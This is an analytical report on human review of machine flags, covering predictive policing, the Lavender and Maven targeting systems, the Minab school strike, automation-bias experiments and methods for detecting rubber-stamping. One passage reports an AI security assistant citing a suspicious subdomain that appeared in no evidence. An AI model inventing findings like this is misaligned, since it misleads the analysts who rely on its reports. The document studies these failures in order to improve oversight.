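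Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and its own patrol-planning software, took on some of Geolitica's staff. The method is still in use. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used some form of predictive policing. US courts still apply risk scores to more than a million defendants a year, according to Pollanen. US border officers use predictive analytics and targeting rules to choose travellers for extra screening, and European governments screen passenger data in a similar way.

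### Which lessons apply to flags on text

The feedback loop applies to a model that learns from an agency's past decisions, as the FBI's tip score did. If the bureau trained a new model only on the social media posts that scored high enough for review, it would learn nothing about the kinds of threat that the old model scored too low. Having staff read some posts from below the threshold, mostly ones that just missed it, would be the equivalent of sending a few patrols to South.

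A language model that works from written criteria does not start with this loop. One can develop if supervisors reword the prompt after looking only at the messages the model flagged, because they will see its false positives but not its false negatives.

The surveillance ceiling applies when a model takes account of someone's history. Several earlier complaints about a man may mean that he is dangerous, or that he lives next to a neighbour who often calls the police, and the agency cannot find out which by adjusting the model. The ceiling does not apply to a model that reads only the message, because the amount of policing in his area does not change the words. Such a model may still treat his dialect or religion as a warning sign, but its developers may be able to fix that fault.

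Ibrahim's case applies to any flag that leaves the system that produced it. If an agency sends a flag to a police force and a border agency and later finds that the flag was based on a wrong translation, it needs a record of who received the flag, and each recipient has to delete or correct its copy. The 78 days that the FBI took to remove cleared people suggest that corrections will be slow without a deadline. An expiry date would also help, because the flag would lapse unless somebody renewed it.

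Plainfield's 0.5% does not apply to text flags, because their precision depends on a different base rate and different evidence. Text flags are also easier to check than the output of either older system. An officer has nothing to check a street forecast against until the shift ends, and a traveller on the watchlist usually cannot see the evidence. An analyst can open the original message behind a flag and find out within minutes whether the model's output matches what the sender wrote. Any judgment about whether the sender will act on it is still a prediction about a person, with the same weaknesses as Chicago's list.

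## What do disputes over military targeting show about human approval?

Armies use software to help choose people and buildings to attack. When critics worry about false positives, officials usually reply that a human approves every strike. How much protection this gives depends on what that person has the time and information to check, and on how free they are to refuse.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It looked for patterns in data about people, whereas Unit 8200's language models process what people say. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), the main account of the system, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

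Lavender's developers gave it data on known militants, and it learned what they had in common, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with another militant or changing phones every few months. It then searched for the same features in data on most of Gaza's population and rated each person from 1 to 100. +972 reported that in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a man Lavender had marked went home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

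Some of the people Lavender marked were police officers, civil defence workers or militants' relatives. Others had the same name and nickname as a militant, or used a phone that had once belonged to one. One officer told Abraham that the developers had included civil defence workers among their examples of Hamas members. If so, the system was repeating a mistake in its training data.

According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why the system had chosen someone. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was male.

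That check can catch a false positive only if the person is a woman. If 3,700 of the people marked were not militants, and 95% of them were men, the check would remove the 185 women and leave the 3,515 men. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If officers spent half an hour on each name instead, 77 of them could finish in a month of eight-hour days. An army at war can probably find 77 officers, so if the checks really took 20 seconds, a shortage of staff does little to explain why they were so quick.

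### What a 10% error rate could mean

Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. Before the army approved the system for general use, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. On this account, the 10% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless people who were flagged.

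To see the difference, suppose that Lavender scored a million adults, of whom 40,000 were militants.

| What the 10% measures | Harmless people flagged | Militants flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are wrong | 3,700 | 33,300 | 90% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 96,000 | 36,000 (if sensitivity is 90%) | 27% |

A false positive rate of 10% does not fit the reported total of 37,000 people marked, because it would have flagged far more harmless people than that. If 10% of flags were wrong, the false positive rate in this example was about 0.4%. That is lower than the rate for most of the language models tested on threats, but it would still mean that 3,700 people were put on a list for possible bombing by mistake.

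The 90% also applies only to the threshold at which the staff took their sample. One source told Abraham that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative. Suppose commanders lowered the threshold and added 10,000 people, half of them militants. Precision across the whole list would fall only from 90% to 81%, even though it would be 50% among the people added.

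The figure also doesn't describe who died. Abraham reported that in the early weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. At the upper limit, a strike on a correctly identified man would kill 20 civilians and one militant. Commanders had set that ratio, so a more precise Lavender would not have changed it.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military denied using AI to decide who is a militant. It told Abraham that such systems only assist its analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that attacking it is lawful.

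An outside study also gives some reason to doubt the 20-second figure. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which examines how West Point cadets take advice from algorithms, says in a footnote that the early reports of seconds-long decisions were "likely incorrect". It argues that the way the army used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. The footnote relies on one newspaper article and does not address the wider controversy, so it does not outweigh the officers' accounts, but those accounts are anonymous. The army could settle the matter with records of how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected, but it has not published any.

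Suppose commanders decide that a rating of 80 is enough for an attack. A reviewer who only has to confirm that the rating is at least 80 will approve attacks on the same harmless people whether the review takes 20 seconds or half an hour. More time helps only if the reviewer has to look at evidence that could show the rating is wrong. Both versions address whether analysts had to do this. The military says they did, and Abraham's sources say that in the early weeks they did not.

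### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources for US commanders. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

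The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was hit on the first day. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites an investigation that found at least one US missile struck the school. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, but three sources told Cohen of CNN that, within a week, the US military's own early reviews had pointed to a US strike.

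The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation as of 26 November, according to O'Connor. Egypt Independent reported that investigators submitted them in April to US Central Command, which runs the war. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The explanations that follow therefore come from the press, which relied mainly on anonymous officials.

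The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. Bloomberg's sources said military records still labelled the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force. The Washington Post (2026) had reported in March that officials believed the building was an arms depot, and Egypt Independent's sources said it was thought to be a naval base. In all these accounts, the military attacked a place it had misidentified, though the accounts may share some sources.

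Reports give two accounts of how warnings were missed or ignored. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed changes at the site years earlier and left a note, but targeting staff missed it because their systems were not connected. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), citing CNN, reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story. Better software might fix the first problem but not the second, because a commander who bypasses a warning has chosen to take the risk.

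The evidence for over-reliance on AI is weaker. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the school among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the investigators' findings. Palantir denies that its software was to blame and says there is no evidence that it was, Outlook India reported. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. They said reviewers had little reason to doubt the target because they had only outdated information.

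These claims are compatible. If people left a wrong label in a database and Maven passed it on, the software worked as designed but its recommendation was wrong, as in the invented case of Omar's phone call. The reports don't establish whether Claude had any part in selecting the school.

The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision on Minab. He is probably right, but that person could have prevented the strike only by knowing, or trying to find out, what the building was now used for. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. At Minab, the recommendation agreed with the official records, so a sceptical analyst would still have needed a recent satellite image or the missing note.

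The US military made similar mistakes before it had Maven's current capabilities. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies what militaries already do.

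### Iran Air Flight 655

People can also do great harm by rejecting a machine's output. On 3 July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. The researchers treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even where it is more reliable than the alternative.

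The crew's rejection may not have been deliberate. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal, while crew members reported a descending fighter. The captain acted on those reports and may not have known that the data contradicted them. He also had very little time. He fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

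A recent false negative made waiting seem dangerous. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another US ship in the Gulf, the *Stark*, and killed 37 sailors. If the captain expected to lose that many people by holding fire, then under the cost rule, counting only deaths, he needed to be $290/(290+37)$, or about 89%, sure that the aircraft was hostile before firing. If he feared losing the whole ship, the required probability would have been much lower.

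Telling reviewers to distrust the machine might have saved lives in Gaza, but it would have been the wrong advice on the *Vincennes*. In both cases, the person deciding needed someone to check the raw intelligence (in Gaza) or the altitude on the screen (on the ship).

### What approval consisted of

| | Lavender | Minab | Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 seconds, according to sources; disputed | Not public | A few minutes, during a battle |
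| Information | Lavender's mark and the target's sex, according to sources; the military says analysts examined each target | Outdated records, according to press reports | Correct data on the ship's system, wrong reports from the crew |
| Authority to refuse | Yes, under the military's stated rules | Presumably, since humans made the final decision | Yes, the captain decided |
| Consequences of refusing | Fewer targets, when superiors were demanding more | Not public | A possible attack on the ship |

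In all three cases, someone apparently had the authority to refuse, but the reviewers lacked the right information, or at least did not use it. Requiring a human to approve every strike does not give reviewers that information or ensure that they use it.

A faster tempo leaves less time to find such information. Kahn and colleagues report that a US unit with 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If 2,000 people work eight hours on 1,000 targets, they can spend 16 hours of staff time on each, while 20 people can spend less than ten minutes. That is an improvement if the software has only taken over searching and copying, but not if people had used some of the lost hours to check whether a building was still a base. Central Command had more than 20 people, and its staff may have prepared many targets long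 before the war, so the time spent on the school is unknown.

More strikes mean more mistakes, even if reviewers take as much care as before. If one target in 1,000 is a school or clinic mislabeled in the records as a base, 13,000 targets will include about 13 such errors.

Supporters of speed have a good argument when a missile launcher is about to fire, because people could die during a delay. The argument is weaker for buildings, which will usually still be there the next day, although an attacker also wants surprise on the first day of a war. By July, the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, which suggests there was time to get newer photographs of many of them before striking.

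Commanders also decide who checks a target before it reaches them. Bloomberg's report said civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's centre for preventing civilian casualties went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The specialists' job was to check for civilians, though nobody can show that a larger staff would have noticed the school.

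Refusing a target has to be safe for the person who does it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people usually blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which should make refusing the easier choice. Commanders can reverse this by rewarding the number of strikes. Abraham's sources described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the campaign in Iran had focused too much on how many targets it hit. Egypt Independent noted that the administration had fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after an analysis it disliked, which may also discourage analysts from giving unwelcome advice. The agency typically carries out the last stage of a strike review, and by early July the Pentagon had not asked it to review the Minab strike.

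## Do analysts defer to the machine or learn to ignore it?

Analysts do both, partly depending on how often the machine has been right before. Automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine, leads to two kinds of error. Analysts make an error of commission when they act on wrong output, such as by referring a man to the police because the model wrongly reported that he was planning to attack a wedding. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as when nobody reads a real threat that scored below the threshold.

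The opposite failure is to dismiss a correct warning. Some people do this because they distrust algorithms in general. Others do it because of alarm fatigue, in which earlier false alarms lead them to expect another.

### Habits that usually work

A reviewer who stops looking at the evidence can still be right most of the time.

| What the reviewer receives | How often the machine is right | Habit that usually works | Error it leads to |
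|---|---|---|---|
| A flag in the running example | 0.9% | Dismissing it | Ignoring a real threat |
| An unflagged message in the running example | 99.999% | Not reading it | Omission |
| A name marked by Lavender | 90%, according to Abraham's sources | Approving it | Commission |

The same analyst can therefore take flags too lightly and rely too much on the absence of a flag. A more accurate machine changes which of these habits gives good results, but it doesn't make anyone check more carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

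A more accurate machine can be the better choice even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one machine is right 90% of the time and its reviewers catch half its mistakes, while another is right 99% of the time and its reviewers catch only a tenth. In 100 cases, about five mistakes remain after review with the first machine and about one with the second. But reviewers are much less likely to clear a person whom the second machine wrongly flags.

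### Identifying aircraft

In the largest experiment on this subject, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person had ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at each picture. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had finished training.

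People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little are overconfident, and people who know a lot understand its limits.

These figures measure switching, though, and switching to a correct answer is a good use of advice. The participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from any source. Telling them that the AI had been extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

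Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
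| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, so the cadets were clearly less likely to follow wrong advice.

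The last row probably overstates how often people in both groups distrusted good advice. Each person had five easy rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so 702 people would have about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis used 1,592, so it seems not to have excluded rounds in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's. Someone who answered correctly at first and kept that answer when the AI agreed would count as rejecting correct advice.

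The comparison also can't show why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other differences. The gap could be due to military training, the kind of student West Point admits, or the three years between the surveys. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The experiment tested only errors of commission, because participants could not correct an answer without first receiving advice.

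### When the AI marks an attack as safe

A Microsoft experiment tested working security analysts for both kinds of error. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 analysts a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Five were real phishing attacks, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. Fifty-two analysts worked without AI, 56 saw the AI's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and 59 saw the emails in the AI's order of priority without knowing that an AI was involved.

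The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono fabricated some. Each queue contained one attack with a fake AI verdict of "not malicious" and one harmless email with a fake verdict of "malicious", both with plausible explanations. Bono told the group with AI that about 80% of the AI's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| The AI's verdict | What the email was | Analysts' error | Without AI | With AI |
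|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Called it malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | An attack | Called it harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Malicious | Harmless | Called it malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | An attack | Called it harmless | 18% | 12% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The second row shows a large omission effect, since analysts missed 2.7 times as many of these attacks when the AI had marked them safe. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), on a Russian security news site, claims that such analysts missed three times as many attacks, probably based on this result.

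The claim applies only to the one attack in five that the AI got wrong. The rates in the table imply that, across all five attacks, analysts missed roughly one with or without AI, and that with AI each analyst called about three harmless emails malicious instead of about seven. Deferring to the AI was a good policy overall, and the harm was concentrated in the cases where the AI was wrong.

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the AI's verdicts that emails were malicious, but the evidence is weak. Each analyst saw only one false flag, so the six-point difference in the third row is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 13 points to an increase of about 25. To detect a real six-point effect reliably, each group would need to judge about 1,100 false flags. Analysts with AI also spent 53% longer on malicious emails, but those emails came at the front of their queue,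 when people may work more slowly because the task is new.

About half the analysts upheld the false flag even without AI. Bono could use only harmless emails that had a believable malicious explanation, so these were probably harder to judge than average. Review by a person who hasn't seen the AI's output therefore doesn't guarantee against false positives, because the same features can mislead both the person and the AI.

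Microsoft's product closes emails that it classifies as harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono, who works for Microsoft, argues that this loses little because analysts tend to agree with the AI. But the analysts still caught 54% of the attacks it had marked safe, and automatic closure would miss all of them. It may be worth having someone read 20 emails to find one attack, but in the running example, analysts would have to read about 99,000 unflagged messages for each missed threat.

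A trial in a working security centre found analysts more willing to overrule flags. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports seven cases in which an AI assistant drafted a verdict of "malicious" and the analyst closed the case as benign. Only one was a clear mistake by the AI, which had misread a reference to known malware in the alert. In others, the security system had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts saw no remaining threat. These cases are too few to estimate how often analysts wrongly accept a flag, but they show that an analyst can overrule the AI even when both have read the facts correctly.

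### Moving part of the way

An analyst does not have to accept a verdict for it to influence them. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. A simple model treats the final estimate as a weighted average:

$$F = (1-w)I + wA$$

where $I$ is the person's own estimate, $A$ is the machine's and $w$ is the weight they give the machine.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how much 28 pathology experts deferred to an AI. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. In their final answers, they gave the AI's estimates a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimates a weight of 0.55.

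In threat triage, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a man is dangerous, and the model's score is 60%. If the analyst gives that score a weight of 0.44, the analyst's estimate would rise to 32%. That is above the 20% threshold for an arrest in the earlier example, even though the analyst still thinks the model's score is too high.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch helped in 29 cases and did harm in 38, or about 7% of the 560 estimates. Earlier medical studies found rates of harmful switching from 6% to 11%.

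The experts' estimates nonetheless became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The AI would therefore seem successful if judged by average error alone, even though these 67 switches did slightly more harm than good.

Some of the switches may have been unrelated to the AI. People often give a different answer when they repeat a difficult estimate, and no comparison group repeated the task without AI. The 7% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the harm the AI caused in this task. The AI was also an image detector that could not produce arguments for its conclusions.

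### Workload, experience, explanations and accountability

The pathologists made half their estimates under a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were just as common with it, at 19 in 280, but the errors in those cases were larger, at 28 percentage points instead of 19. The pathologists also gave the AI more weight when time was short. Earlier research is divided, and some studies found that people relied on machines less under time pressure. A heavy workload could lead threat analysts to approve flags unread or to close them unread, depending on which clears the queue with less trouble.

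The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), the statistical model's estimates imply that those with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five, but only two of the 28 were in the least experienced group. Experience also helps only if a person finds out whether their earlier judgements were right. A pathologist can sometimes check an estimate by counting cells, while a threat analyst may refer people for 15 years and rarely learn which were dangerous.

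Pathologists who felt surer of an answer while using the AI tended to have relied on it more. If a reviewer says they are very confident in a flag, the agency can't assume that they checked it independently.

Language models add fluent explanations, which may help or mislead analysts. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security questions to 11 master's students working alone and ten others who could use any language model. Only 18% of the first group correctly said that one harmless message was not phishing, compared with 88% of the second. The students with a model also gave more uniform answers. Uniformity is good when the model is right, but a second reviewer who consults the same model as the first may add very little.

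With so few students, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The study also did not test what happens when a fluent explanation is wrong. Bono's false verdicts came with explanations, but the published comparison does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. The assistant in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* once cited a web subdomain as suspicious when it appeared neither in the alert nor in anything the assistant's tools had found. An invented detail like this may persuade a reviewer more than a bare score, because it looks like the result of an investigation.

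Accountability can make people check more carefully, but the effect depends on what they are accountable for. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, volunteers in a flight simulation made fewer automation bias errors when they expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance. If an agency holds analysts accountable only for missed attacks, approving a doubtful flag becomes the safe choice, because they can blame the machine for a false alarm but not for a real threat they dismissed.

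### How false alarms teach people to ignore warnings

People often respond to alarms at about the rate the alarms have proved true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants did this, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were true.

That is a poor strategy when alarms look alike. If analysts did the same with the 10,089 flags in the running example, where precision is 0.9%, they would open about 90 flags more or less at random and find, on average, fewer than one of the 90 real threats. Under the cost rule, they should give every flag a second reading. Real analysts would do better because they can see the messages, and some look much more dangerous than others. The experiment also used far more reliable alarms, so applying its result to a precision of 0.9% is an extrapolation.

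Computer security teams have worked under these conditions for years. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes analysts who process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a tiny fraction are real intrusions. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the theft of customer data from the American retailer Target as an example of the possible consequences. Security software had warned the company, but the warnings were missed among the other alerts. As with the Parkland tip, nobody can be sure that staff would have acted if there had been fewer alarms.

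Analysts may ignore alerts because they lack time, even if they trust them. Antipov cites a February 2026 survey by Vectra AI, a company that sells threat detection, in which 1,450 security specialists reported an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day and said that 63% went unhandled. At that volume, even an analyst who believed every alert would have to leave most of them unread. Hiring more staff would ease a shortage of time, but it would do little to help analysts who have learned that opening an alert is usually pointless.

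### What rarity does to human judgement

People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear, even without a machine. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with a mock baggage search. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, searchers were four times as likely to miss one, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same scans in a session where half of them showed cancer, they missed 12%.

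One cause is that searchers become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people then find a smaller share of the targets but also raise fewer false alarms. They decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer objects before giving up. The effect is hard to remove, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

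Flagging messages makes threats less rare for the analyst, but not by enough to avoid this problem. In the running example, one flagged message in 112 is a real threat, close to the 1% in the mock baggage search. If analysts missed 30% of the flagged threats, as the radiologists did with cancers, they would miss 27 of the 90. Reading text differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect could be quite different. The two tasks are probably most alike when an analyst skims a long conversation for the one sentence that matters.

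Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. Neither warning participants about the effect nor paying them to be consistent prevented it.

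For threat analysts, this would mean more false positives. A message that seemed like an ordinary outburst during a month with many real threats might look alarming in a quiet one. Even a small effect could matter. If analysts upheld 2% of the false flags in the running example instead of 1%, they would refer another 100 harmless people, more than the 90 real threats among the flags.

Feedback may explain why the two lines of research disagree. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues, including both Levari and Wolfe, reported that people became less willing to report a rare target if they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more willing if they weren't told. Threat analysts seldom learn the truth about a borderline message, which suggests that their idea of a threat will widen when threats become rare. But if they hear back only when the police find nothing, they may learn to dismiss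 flags. Nobody appears to have tested this on threatening messages.

### What is known about intelligence analysts

No public experiment appears to have measured how often working intelligence analysts uphold a language model's false flags. The nearest evidence comes from people in similar positions. The security analysts in Bono's experiment have the most similar occupation, but they were looking for phishing, which an analyst can often confirm or rule out by checking a web address or an attachment. A threat analyst may have only someone's words and no way to check what they meant.

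The earlier experiment by Nitzl and colleagues covered intelligence analysis but did not test whether people could recognise the AI tool's mistakes. The Israeli officer who caught the "payment" mistranslation shows that an analyst can correct a machine, while the accounts of 20-second approvals suggest that others did not try. These stories come from anonymous sources and cannot show which behaviour is more common.

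Concern inside the US intelligence community in 2026 extends beyond wrong verdicts. Analysts increasingly use language models to summarise reports and suggest hypotheses, so a model can influence which question an analyst asks before there is a conclusion to accept or reject. Junior analysts may also have fewer of the arguments with senior colleagues that teach them to judge evidence. These predictions are reasonable, but the public evidence for them is mostly argument rather than measurement.

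The aircraft and pathology experiments could not have detected this kind of influence because they measured how far people moved from their own initial answer towards the machine's. An FBI examiner who sees the software's summary and score before reading the tip has no initial answer to compare. If the examiner agrees with the software, the agency's records will look the same whether the examiner reached that view independently or never considered another one.

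## Which kinds of review keep an analyst's judgement independent?

Review is independent if the analyst could have disagreed with the model and would have recorded the disagreement. An analyst who approves a flag without an examination that could have led them to reject it is rubber-stamping. An agency's records rarely reveal rubber-stamping, because an approval looks the same whether or not anyone read the message.

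### How to detect rubber-stamping

Suppose reviewers uphold 30% of the 10,089 flags in the running example, or about 3,027. Only 90 flags are correct, so even if the reviewers uphold all of those, at least 97% of the flags they uphold are wrong. More generally, if $p$ is the precision before review and $u$ is the share of flags that reviewers uphold,

$$\text{precision after review} \le \frac{p}{u}$$

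Upholding 30% may be sensible if the 3,027 flags go to a more careful reader, but if they go to the police, officers will visit at least 2,937 harmless people.

The formula works only if the agency knows the precision of its flags. Otherwise, it cannot judge a reviewer by the agreement rate. Given 10,000 flags, one reviewer might uphold 100 and find 80 of the real threats, while another upholds 100 at random and finds, on average, fewer than one. Both agree with the model 1% of the time. A high agreement rate is just as hard to interpret, since a reviewer who approves 90% of a list that is 90% correct may have removed all the mistakes or none of them.

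The agreement rate mixes two numbers that the agency needs separately. If $h$ is the share of correct flags that reviewers uphold and $f$ is the share of false flags they uphold, then

$$u = ph + (1-p)f$$

An agency can measure both $h$ and $f$ by planting test cases whose right answer it already knows. Airports do something similar by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted items. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they fall below a minimum.

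The test cases have to look real, because a reviewer who can recognise a test may be careful only during tests. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's images, they judged that about a third looked artificial or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. An agency could make its test messages more realistic by taking them from closed cases and changing the names. It would also need a hidden label on each one, so that nobody sends the police to respond to a test.

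Airports plant only threats, but doing the same in triage would be a mistake because a reviewer who upheld every flag would get a perfect score. The agency also needs to plant harmless messages with convincing false flags, as Bono did with phishing emails. If reviewers uphold none of 300 planted false flags, the agency can be 95% confident that they uphold fewer than 1% of such flags. The rate needs to be about that low because even 1% of the false flags would outnumber the real threats. At three test cases a day, one reviewer would take 100 working days to see 300, so small teams would have to pool their results.

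Planted threats may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of the ordinary targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, with hardly any more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets of the same kind. An agency would have to plant about 436 threats in the running example's queue to raise their share from 0.9% to 5%, and analysts would have 4% more to read. But a threat is much more ambiguous than a letter T, so analysts who expect more threats might also uphold more false flags.

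Another check is blind re-review, in which a second analyst judges a random sample of upheld and dismissed flags without seeing the model's output or the first decision. If the first reviewers upheld 30% of the sample and the blind reviewers uphold 5%, the model's output may have swayed the first group. An agency can test this by hiding the output for a random tenth of the queue and comparing decisions with those on the rest. Blind re-review does not show who was right, though, because two people working independently can make the same mistake, as Bono's analysts did without AI.

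A log of what reviewers opened is the easiest evidence to collect on whether they checked a flag. Someone who approves a flag on a four-minute call after 20 seconds, without playing the recording, cannot have checked it. The log can't confirm that a reviewer did check, because they may have opened a file without reading it.

These measurements would also show whether training works. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft experiments, told Defense One (2026) that training could reduce automation bias in military staff. An agency could test this by training a random half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' results on planted cases.

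### Judging the original first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a machine's answer. In triage, the analyst would read the original message, record a judgement and only then see the model's summary, score and reasons. Forensic scientists follow a similar rule when they examine a trace from a crime scene before they see the suspect's sample.

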